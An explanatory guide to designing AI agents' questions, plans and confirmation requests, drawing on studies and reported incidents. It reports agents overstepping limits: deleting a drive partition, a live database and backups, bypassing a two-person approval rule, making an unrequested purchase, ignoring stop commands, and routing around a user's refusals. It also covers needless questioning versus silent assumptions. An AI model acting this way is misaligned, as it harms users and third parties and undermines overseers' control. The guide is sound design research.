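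The researchers also ran the policies with agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol, which chose suppliers while a script played the person. When searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% on average if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11% average came from only ten sets of tasks and had a standard deviation of 27%. The agents made no mistakes, so the experiment tested scheduling, and the documents may have been easier to interpret than real ones.

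The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the agents know the probabilities. Underestimating the person's availability by 0.2 raised the cost by up to 10%. The largest omission is that an agent can never act on a guess, which had the lowest cost once the guess about Peter Clark reached 97%. The model is therefore most useful for details that the agent cannot safely guess.

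### Silent assumptions and needless questions

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how coding agents perform when they get too little information. They had GPT-4o shorten the complete descriptions of 500 real software problems, removing details such as error messages and code. The agents worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one plus a compulsory round of questions to the user. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user, answering from the full description and saying so when the description did not contain the answer.

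Asking improved every model's results, by up to 74% compared with working from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Asking did not save the agents any work. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it could not.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made questions optional and gave each agent either a full or a short description, with one of three instructions. In the neutral instruction, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, they told it that asking was critical to success. For each instruction, the table gives the share of short descriptions on which the agent failed to ask, followed by the share of full descriptions on which it asked needlessly.

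| Model | Neutral | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Encouragement changed how often most of these models asked, but it didn't make them much better at telling when they needed to. Llama went from asking about half the time to asking almost every time, whether or not the description was complete. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4, under strong encouragement, reduced both errors, asking unnecessarily and failing to ask when it needed to. A designer who adds "ask if unsure" to an agent's instructions should therefore test the agent on both complete and incomplete requests.

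All of these models are now old, and the shortened descriptions were vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include some error messages or code. The simulated user was probably also more cooperative than a real one. But the much newer models that Ning and colleagues tested also asked too little.

In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) found similar imbalances when models reviewed an agent's proposed actions and chose whether to carry them out, ask the user or refuse. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should have allowed, but allowed more than 57% of those it should have asked about. The strongest general models in the test, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the right choice about 70% to 73% of the time. Two language models labelled the correct choices, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the test set, so the labels are partly a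 matter of judgement.

Users see every needless question, but they may notice an unstated assumption only when the result is wrong, if at all. A designer who relies on complaints will hear more about the questions and may make the agent ask too few.

### Writing a good question

The content of a question matters as much as the decision to ask it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, yet they got nearly the same amount of information. Claude explored the code first and asked about what it could not find there. In about 19% of problems, the user told Qwen which files to change, but Qwen searched the code for them anyway. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any existing workarounds, and DeepSeek asked about technical details that the user often didn't know. The most useful questions were about what the software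 should do and exactly how it was failing, which someone reporting a problem can usually answer.

An agent should ask related questions together so that the user has to return to the task only once. Suppose returning takes 0.4 minutes, each answer takes 0.1, and the agent has three doubts that would each lose the user 0.3 minutes on average if it guessed. A question asked alone takes 0.5 minutes to save 0.3, but asking all three together takes 0.7 minutes and saves 0.9. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* notes that people who oversee agents often check in for a while and answer several questions at once, so it helps to have the questions ready by then. The agent should still hold back any question that another answer might make unnecessary.

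The agent should also state the default it will use if the user doesn't reply. The research assistant could write: "I found three authors called Peter Clark. I'll use the computer scientist you cited last year unless you tell me otherwise by noon." A user who agrees can ignore the message. If the user never sees it, the agent uses its 80% guess, which is no worse than if it had not asked.

A default makes it easier for the user to agree without reading. With the earlier numbers, the question is worth asking only if the user would notice a wrong default more than a quarter of the time (0.2 × 10 × 0.25 = 0.5 minutes). The user can spot a mistake more easily if the question gives the field and a well-known paper as well as the name. If the user doesn't reply, it is reasonable for the agent to go ahead with a list of papers, which it can redo, but not with a payment or a deletion.

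*Value of Information* adds that users should be free to decline a question. Someone in a hurry may prefer a rough result now to a better one after answering three questions, and others may not want to reveal a budget or a medical detail. If the agent has offered a default, it can proceed with that when the user declines.

While it waits, the agent should continue with work that does not depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. The research assistant can set up the format of the reading list or search for papers by the other authors the user named. It should not start summarising the computer scientist's papers, because it would have to discard the summaries if the user meant a different Peter Clark.

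## Setting plans and instructions without over-constraining the agent

Once an agent knows what the user wants, the user can fix every step in advance, fix only some, or leave the method to the agent. Detailed instructions leave less to the agent's judgement, which seems safer, but an agent that follows them closely may get stuck when a step turns out to be impossible, or miss a better route.

A list of steps is also the easiest plan to approve, because the user can compare each step with what they would have done themselves. A promise to stay within a budget is harder to judge, since the user can't see what the agent will buy. A designer who wants quick approvals will therefore tend to produce plans in which every choice has already been made.

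### One business trip, three briefs

Suppose a user has a meeting in Leeds at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and wants an agent to arrange the journey and a hotel for Tuesday night. The user could write any of these briefs:

- a list of steps: book the 5 p.m. train on Tuesday, book a room at the Station Hotel, and book a taxi from there for 9.30 the next morning;
- a set of limits: spend at most £300 on the train and the hotel, arrive by 9 p.m. on Tuesday, and stay within a kilometre of the meeting;
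- a bare goal: "sort out my trip to Leeds for Wednesday's meeting".

In each case the agent buys a train ticket for £110, tries to book the Station Hotel and finds that it is full.

The agent with the list of steps has no instruction for this. It can stop and ask, but if the user is busy all afternoon, the other rooms nearby may sell out. It can choose another hotel, but it doesn't know whether the user picked the Station Hotel for its price, its location or its loyalty points. If it carries on down the list, it will send a taxi to a hotel where the user is not staying.

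The agent with the limits has £190 left for a room. It looks for another hotel within a kilometre of the meeting, finds one for £150, books it and tells the user. If no hotel meets every limit, it can ask a narrow question, such as whether the user would rather pay £40 over the budget or stay three kilometres away.

The agent given only the goal also finds another room easily, but it has little to judge the room by. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday. The user had given it the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times, but it books scenic flights with several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meeting and some guided tours. A limit on the distance from the meeting would have ruled out the resort, though not the tours.

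Suppose Leeds has ten hotels, three of which would suit the user, and each has a 30% chance of being full, independently of the others. The hotel named in the list of steps would be full 30% of the time. All three suitable hotels would be full only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so the agent given limits would rarely have to come back to the user. The agent given only the goal would almost always find a room, but an agent choosing at random would pick an unsuitable one 70% of the time, though a real agent would choose better.

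Hotels don't fill up independently, because a trade fair could fill all three at once or push their prices above £190. The limits would then over-constrain the agent too. The user can reduce this problem by saying which limit the agent may exceed and by how much, for example by allowing another £50 for a room close to the meeting.

Specific steps are still useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't, or when the method itself matters, as when an employer requires staff to book through a particular site. Giving the reason for a step helps the agent adapt if the step can't be followed. If the user asks for "the Station Hotel, because it's five minutes' walk from the meeting" and the hotel is full, the agent knows to look for another one near the meeting.

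### Editing a plan before it runs

An agent can draft the plan and let the user edit it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way and calls the approach co-planning. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, first asks a question if the request is unclear. It then lists the steps in ordinary language, each with a title, details and the name of the component that will carry it out, such as the one that controls the browser. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan, and the agent starts work only after the user accepts the plan.

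One purpose of co-planning is to let users add what they know. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. The request was clear, so a clarifying question about it would not have helped.

Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which can be far more flexible than a list. For instance, a program could include steps to take if a hotel is full. They chose ordinary language because users find it easier to read, and made up for some of the lost flexibility by letting the agent replan. In each round of work, the Orchestrator checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. If it does, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it.

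The plans were usually short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks, so they left most small choices to the agent. On the fourth, a set of 53 browser puzzles, the agent replanned in 52.9% of tasks. The researchers had turned approvals off for these tests. With approvals on, a user would have had to look at a second plan in about half of the puzzles.

To measure the value of human involvement, the developers added a simulated user to 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and reading files. The simulated user commented on plans, helped when the agent got stuck, and answered the question itself if the agent gave no answer. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of tasks. It completed 51.9% when the simulated user had a human-written plan for the task, and 42.6% when the simulated user had no such plan but ran on a stronger model.

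These gains don't measure co-planning by itself. In the better condition, the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks and gave it away by accident in some others. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, which is now old.

The developers then watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once. Participants often edited the plan before it ran, usually to add a preference. Several found it easy to put their wishes into a plan, and one found editing easier than writing a plan from scratch. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. Three were disappointed when the agent did not take up their changes. Nobody used a version without co-planning, so the study can't show whether the plans improved the work.

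A plan can be shorter if it concentrates on what the user might object to. Bansal and colleagues suggest giving less detail about steps the user expects and more about surprising ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that coding agents keep control of low-level actions and bring users the decisions that involve real alternatives, trade-offs or commitments. In the Leeds example, the user would see the choice between a nearby hotel and a cheaper one, but not which search pages the agent will open. The proposal is untested, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents still lack a principled way to identify these decisions.

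### Approving a plan that only looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involvement in planning helps people judge an agent. The researchers divided 248 online participants into four groups: one could edit the agent's plan, one supervised each action as the agent carried out the plan, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone worked through the same six simulated tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered the whole request with every necessary detail.

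Three of the agent's plans had faults and three were correct. The table gives the rating of each original plan and the share of participants in each group whose task ended with a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Edited the plan | Supervised the actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
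| Booking a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing slightly improved the worst plan but made the good ones worse. The alarm plan's average rating fell from 5 to 4.3 in one of the groups that could edit it and to 4.8 in the other, and significantly fewer participants ended up with the right alarms. The overall averages did not differ significantly. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

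The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan with any other rating. Participants' trust was well placed about half the time in all four groups, so involvement in planning did not by itself produce well-placed trust. Of the participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each faulty plan. The plans were convincing, He and colleagues suggest, because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required.

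This measure is rather harsh on the participants, because a plan's rating did not always predict the result. With no user involved, the agent paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time from a plan rated 3, yet the researchers counted trust in that plan as misplaced. They counted trust in the Japan plan as well placed, although the agent got the trip right only 6% of the time. The Japan plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request when carrying it out. Supervising the agent's actions helped with this error, which approving the plan could not have prevented.

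The currency task is a clear case of over-constraint. The user wanted two transactions, but the agent's plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out the second transaction. People supervising the work might notice the omission, but they could not add a step once the work had begun. None of the 64 participants who supervised the actions without first editing the plan got a correct result.

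Newer models write better plans than GPT-3.5, and few products force an agent to take exactly one action per step, so editing a plan may do less damage now. The participants were also working on tasks that weren't their own, so they had few preferences to add. The result about trust depends less on the model, because people can find any well-organised plan convincing. He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step while the user is still editing. In the currency task, the user would have seen a single transaction where they wanted two.

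### How long should standing instructions be?

Programmers often keep instructions that apply to every task in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, stored with their code, which a coding agent reads before starting work. The file may describe how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. Its length matters because the agent has to take account of the whole file even for a small change.

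In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written instruction files for agents, averaging 641 words. Compared with having no file, files generated by the agents lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The files raised costs by more than 20% on average.

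Costs rose because the agents followed the instructions, exploring more of the code and running more tests whether or not the task called for it. Overviews of the project, a common part of these files, did not help. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and including only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention. They counted a task as a success if the code passed its tests, so their results would not show a benefit such as more consistent style. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that Gloaguen and colleagues did not establish which kinds of instruction caused the harm.

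Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that the developers' file reduced both running time and output. They gave OpenAI's Codex 124 small changes to make in ten projects, with and without the file. With it, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17%. They suspect that the agent needed to explore less because the file described the project. They did not test whether the code was correct, but they checked 50 results by hand to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

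The two studies are hard to reconcile. Both used Codex with versions of GPT-5.2, but in Gloaguen's tests Codex took slightly more steps with the developers' file (13.6 on average, against 12.1). Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines, and kept only files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. Such a file may save time when the main difficulty is finding where to make a small change, but add work when the agent has a larger problem to solve. Neither study tested this explanation.

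A third experiment, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), found no clear effect on correctness. It compared ways of providing this information to Claude Code and Codex over 288 runs on 17 tasks, and ruled out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents mostly failed because they designed or connected the code badly, which a description of the project could not fix. The two agents also had different borderline tasks, which they might either pass or fail. Only these tasks can show whether a file helps, so studies that use different agents may reach different conclusions from similar files.

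A long list of rules can also lead an agent to break rules it would follow if given them alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) asked models to write Python code that followed several style rules at once. When the only rule was a maximum line length, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 97%. When five other rules were added, Gemini followed the line-length rule 20% of the time and Claude 2%.

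Those models are long out of date. Newer ones can probably handle more rules, but there may still be a limit. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules about which keywords to include. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of rules and then got worse quickly. A designer who tests an agent with 10 rules could therefore miss a problem that appears at 200.

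The experiments don't give an ideal length for an instruction file, but they do suggest editing it by removing one instruction at a time, running the agent on typical tasks, and restoring the instruction only if the work gets worse in a way that matters to the user.

### When to reopen an approved plan

A user approves a plan based on what is known at the time. The agent should reopen the plan when a step becomes impossible, when carrying on would break one of the user's limits, or when it learns something that would probably have changed the user's choice. In the Leeds example, the meeting might move to Thursday. The user may also change their mind. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working, and 10 of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study changed the plan during a task. The agent did not always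 adapt. One participant complained that it seemed to have a set idea of what to do and ignored an option they had added.

An agent can make some changes without asking the user first. If the user approved a set of limits, the agent can replace a fully booked hotel with another that meets them and mention it afterwards. If the user approved a particular hotel, the agent has to ask, unless the user has explained what made that hotel suitable. One practical reason to put limits in the plan along with the steps is that the user then approves acceptable substitutes in advance.

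When a user asks for a change to the plan, the agent often doesn't need to ask for approval again. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the new plan. The user has already approved the change by requesting it, but if the agent has to alter another step to make the change work, it should ask about that step.

Three participants, including one of those who had complained about the second approval, also wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. The two complaints are consistent, because someone who has already read a nine-step plan gains little from rereading all of it and might overlook the one step that changed. A message containing only the change takes less time to read and is harder to approve by mistake. Mozannar and colleagues did not test such a message, and the participants did not ask for the rest of the plan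 to be hidden, so the full version should remain easy to open.

The message also has to cover any other steps the change affects. For the trip to Leeds, the agent could write: "The Station Hotel is full. The Park Hotel has a room for £150, which is £20 more, and it's 600 metres from your meeting. I'd move the taxi pick-up there. Your train is already booked and stays the same." The message should mention the train because the user may want to change something the agent has already done. Four participants in the study wanted to go back to a completed step, alter it and have the agent continue from there. An agent can redo a recipe search, but it may not be able to get a refund on a train ticket.

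## Choosing which actions need confirmation

Approving a plan rarely means approving every action in it. An office manager who tells an agent to "deal with this month's invoices" has not agreed to each payment, but also doesn't want to be asked about every file the agent opens. For each action, the agent can proceed silently, proceed and report it, ask first, or refuse.

A confirmation request is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the time it takes, but the agent seldom knows either figure for a particular action. Designers can instead sort actions by features that are easier to observe:

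- whether the action can be undone;
- who else it affects;
- what it costs;
- whether the user actually authorised it;
- whether it is new in this setting.

How bad a mistake would be depends mostly on whether the action can be reversed, what it costs and how it affects other people. Whether the action was authorised and how unfamiliar it is to the agent help more in judging how likely a mistake is.

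### Testing the criteria

Whether an action can be undone depends on more than its type. A deleted file usually goes to a recycle bin, where the user can restore it. But when someone asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear the cache of one project, it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this case in its analysis of 695 publicly reported failures of chatbots and agents. If a designer treats all deletions alike, the agent will ask too often before deletions that can be undone or too rarely before those that can't.

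Reversibility is also a poor guide to when an agent should ask before reading a file. Reading leaves the file unchanged, but the disclosure can't be undone. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, yet 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. At least 64 people must have given both answers, so they cared about what a file contained as well as what the agent would do with it.

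Actions that affect other people are harder to undo, because a user can delete their own copy of an email but not the recipient's. There are also limits to what the user can authorise. If an agent asks the office manager whether to send a colleague's medical note to a supplier, the manager's approval is not enough. Wang and her co-authors describe an incident in which Amazon's agent Kiro, working with an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, and the people who lost access had never dealt with the agent.

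Financial cost is the easiest criterion to measure, but checking the price of each action separately can miss a large total. Twelve subscriptions at £90 each would all fall under a £100 limit but add up to £1,080. A spending limit also misses losses that don't involve money, such as the harm from an email sent to the wrong person.

An agent can have technical permission to do something that its user hasn't authorised. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his stored card. He had given it the means to pay but had only asked for information. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Wang and colleagues found that the system went beyond what the user had delegated in 261 of their 695 incidents. Many of these involved simpler tools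 than agents, and public reports don't show how often such things happen.

The agent also has to consider who is giving the instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority to text that a model finds in a web page or a tool's output unless someone with authority delegates it. An invoice marked "pay today" therefore doesn't authorise payment, but the manager can do so by telling the agent to pay the invoices in a certain folder.

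Novelty matters because a first payment to a supplier is more likely to be wrong than a twentieth. In Salerno's survey, 63.6% of respondents said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected. Deciding what counts as new is difficult. An agent may have paid the same supplier every month for a year, but if the latest invoice gives a different bank account, the manager needs to know about the new account. The agent should compare the recipient, amount and account with earlier payments, rather than only checking whether it has paid an invoice before.

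### An email sent without a preview

Users' reactions do not depend only on the stakes. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing it to the student first. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5.

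| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Emailing a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to be asked about the email significantly more than about any other task. All 20 commented that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without their approval.

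The assignment check had the highest stakes, since choosing the wrong file could affect a grade, but it was the action students least wanted to be asked about. The agent only identified the file, and the students could check it before submitting anything themselves.

The study can't show which feature of the email mattered most, because the email differed from the assignment check in several ways. It could not be recalled, it was meant for another person, and that person was a professor. It also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so disappointment with the text may explain some of the lost trust. All the students studied computer science at one university and did the tasks in the same order. The strong reaction is more striking because the email went to a test account that no professor would read.

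These ratings measure what people want from an agent, not whether the students would have caught a mistake in a preview. But they suggest that people may object to an unauthorised action even if it turns out well, which a calculation of lost time leaves out. The journalist, for example, might have objected even if he had needed eggs.

### When the criteria conflict

The task told the students to have the email sent, so in one sense they had authorised it. One of them acknowledged this but still expected to review the message first, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. The email did not yet exist when they gave the instruction. It would be reasonable to treat an instruction as authorising only what the user has seen or specified. If the manager dictates a message and says "send it", the agent can send it, but the manager should see any message the agent composes before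 it goes out.

Some actions cannot be undone but hardly matter. Asking before permanently deleting a temporary file that the agent created a minute earlier would only waste the user's time. Other actions are easy to undo but cause trouble in the meantime. A renamed shared folder can be changed back in a few seconds, but colleagues' links to it may not work until then. The agent could rename a folder that only the manager uses and report the change, but it should ask before renaming one the whole office depends on.

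Waiting can have irreversible consequences too. Suppose a supplier will cut off the office's internet at 5 p.m. unless the agent pays an overdue bill, and the manager is on a flight. If the agent asks the manager and waits for a reply, it has in effect decided not to pay by the deadline. It could ask a deputy if the manager has named one. Without a deputy or a standing instruction, urgency is a weak reason to pay, since fraudulent invoices also tend to seem urgent.

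### Sorting an office agent's actions

The table applies the criteria to the office manager's agent. In this example, the manager has asked the agent to handle the month's invoices and related emails, and has allowed it to pay regular suppliers up to £100 per invoice and £1,000 in total.

| Action | What the agent should do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order in the invoices folder | Act silently | The task requires it and it changes nothing |
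| Draft a reply to a supplier | Act silently | Nobody outside the office sees a draft |
| Save a summary in a new spreadsheet | Act and report | It is easy to delete, but the manager may not expect it |
| Move duplicate scans to the recycle bin | Act and report | The manager can restore them, but only if they know |
| Pay a regular supplier's £80 invoice that matches an order | Act and report | It is familiar and within the agreed limits |
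| Open a colleague's sick-leave record | Ask first | It discloses private information and the task doesn't seem to need it |
| Send the reply to the supplier | Ask first | It reaches someone outside and the manager has not seen it |
| Pay a £2,400 invoice with new bank details | Ask first | It is costly, unfamiliar and hard to recover |
| Permanently delete last year's invoices | Ask first | Nobody can restore them and the accountant may need them |
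| Forward all office email to an unknown outside address | Refuse | It exposes other people's data and continues after the task |
| Erase the record of who approved payments | Refuse | It destroys evidence that others rely on |

Chen and colleagues labeled agents' actions using guidelines that sort them in a similar way, into fourteen patterns. In four, the agent may act, including by reading or making a single limited change. In another five, the agent must ask, which applies when a necessary detail is missing, the authority is unclear, the action is irreversible with a large effect, the target is ambiguous, or the agent has not checked the current state of something. The agent should refuse in the other five, which cover leaking data, tampering with records, stealing credentials, harming a particular person and disabling a service.

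Their scheme has no separate category for acting and then reporting, but the student study shows why one would be useful. In the scheduling task, OpenClaw saved a file as well as giving its answer, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find it. One sentence telling them about the file would have prevented the surprise, without their having to approve it in advance.

An agent should refuse actions that a hurried "yes" should not be enough to permit. Chen and his co-authors describe their refusal patterns as unacceptable whatever the user intends, but some of these patterns are defined by a lack of authorisation, such as sending data to an "unauthorized recipient". A company might have a good reason to forward its email to an outside service. An agent that refuses should therefore say who could authorise the action, such as the company's system administrator, instead of leaving the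 manager to rephrase the request.

The boundary between acting and asking also depends on the setting. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the probability that an action belongs in each category. If refusal is the most probable category, the model refuses. Otherwise, it lets the agent act when

P(act) ÷ [P(act) + P(ask)] ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the designer chooses. Suppose the model gives an action a 60% chance of being one to carry out, 30% of being one to ask about and 10% of being one to refuse. The left side is then 0.67. The thresholds that best balanced needless questions against missing ones were 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a system that tracks support requests. The agent would therefore ask before taking this action in the password manager and go ahead in the other two. Lowering τ produces fewer questions, but never turns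 a refusal into permission.

This model chose the right category for 91% of test actions, and for 85% of actions in an email service it had not been trained on. It had an advantage over general models because its training examples were labelled under the same guidelines as the test. The result shows that a model can learn to apply a set of criteria consistently, but not that users would agree with those criteria.

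### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Developers also give their models general principles for cases that no table covers. In the *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025, OpenAI asks the model to take "extra care" with actions that can be difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It treats misunderstanding as a separate risk, since a user might say "clean up my desktop" and the assistant might delete all the files. OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

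The desktop example is realistic. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and lost a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs.

In a separate explanation of its approach, OpenAI says agents should fill in missing details themselves but carefully control "real-world side effects". On that principle, the office agent could choose a spreadsheet's layout without asking, but would need to be much more careful about who it sends the spreadsheet to.

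Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail to cover every situation. They consider firm rules most useful when mistakes are so severe that predictability is critical, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage attempts to manipulate the model.

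The invoice with new bank details arguably meets all three conditions. The office may never recover the money, a convincing letter might fool the model, and a fraudster would benefit from persuading the agent to pay. A rule that the agent must always ask before paying a new account therefore fits Anthropic's approach, even though that approach favours judgement. A rule that it must ask before every email would be harder to justify, because needless questions are unhelpful, and Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially" safe.

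OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction only when two of its highest-level rules conflict. These rules mostly prohibit things such as contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law, so the default does not apply just because an agent is unsure about an ordinary task.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. A designer who needs confirmation before every payment to a new account is safer building that requirement into the payment software than relying on the model to ask.

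### What a request should contain

A user can't judge a request that reads "Allow the payment tool to run? Yes / No". For the invoice with new bank details, the agent could write:

"Pay £2,400 to Harlow Print for invoice 1182? The account number is different from the one you paid in March. The money would leave today and the bank may not be able to recover it."

The manager could then pay, correct the details, hold the payment while they phone the supplier, or refuse it. The request covers the action, its target, its consequence and whether the manager could undo it, and it offers options besides yes and no. It also includes the changed account number, which is the reason for asking.

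The most important fact should come early in a request, because people don't read every part. In Salerno's survey, 31.8% of respondents said they check the file named in a request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or the title. Readers who focus on the title would learn more from "Pay a new account" than from "Run payment tool".

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request should show whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. They did not test this design, but it matches how some practitioners already decide. One interviewee asks for the reason when an agent proposes to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally, with backups in case of a mistake. A request to delete a folder could therefore include the reason and the time of the last backup.

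Approval should cover only what the request showed. The same interviewee once approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. If the amount or the account changes after the manager approves a payment, the agent should ask again.

Refusals need similar precision. This interviewee also refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route avoided what they had meant to forbid. Users often want the agent to find another way, so Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. With the invoice, "don't pay this account" would leave the agent free to pay Harlow's old account, but "don't pay Harlow until I've spoken to them" would rule out paying either account.

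### Alternatives to asking

A designer can often protect the user without making the agent ask before each action. The alternatives differ mainly in what happens if the user does nothing.

| Alternative | Example | If the user does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | The agent shows the email as the recipient will see it | The email stays unsent | The user still has to stop and read it |
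| Draft | The agent leaves the email in the drafts folder | The email stays unsent | The user may forget about it |
| Undo period | The system holds the email for ten minutes before sending it | The email goes out | The user may not see it in time |
| Batch | The agent puts the day's payments in one request | The payments wait | One bad payment is easy to miss among many |
| Spending limit | The agent pays matching invoices up to a set total | The payments go out | Small mistakes pass without a check |

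A preview improves a confirmation request but doesn't replace it. When Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 students which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. For an email, a draft gives the same protection with one less step, because the user approves the message by sending it. Drafts suit messages that can wait until the user next opens the mailbox.

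An undo period suits actions that are frequent and usually right. If an agent sends 40 routine acknowledgements a day, approving them at 15 seconds each would take the manager ten minutes, while glancing at them in a list for three seconds each would take two. The system has to delay the effect of each action, because a stop button is often too slow. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, and an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails from a user's inbox despite repeated commands to stop.

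Batching payments saves time for the same reason that grouping clarifying questions does. The agent can make a batch of 20 payments easier to check by separating the 18 invoices that match an order from the two that don't, and letting the manager approve or reject each payment. Payments due before the next batch need their own requests.

A spending limit needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment, or the agent could make any number of small purchases. In the office example, the manager could lose at most £1,000 a month without being asked. The limits wouldn't stop an £80 payment to the wrong supplier, so the agent should still report every payment. They also don't protect against harms that don't involve money, such as sending out a confidential file.

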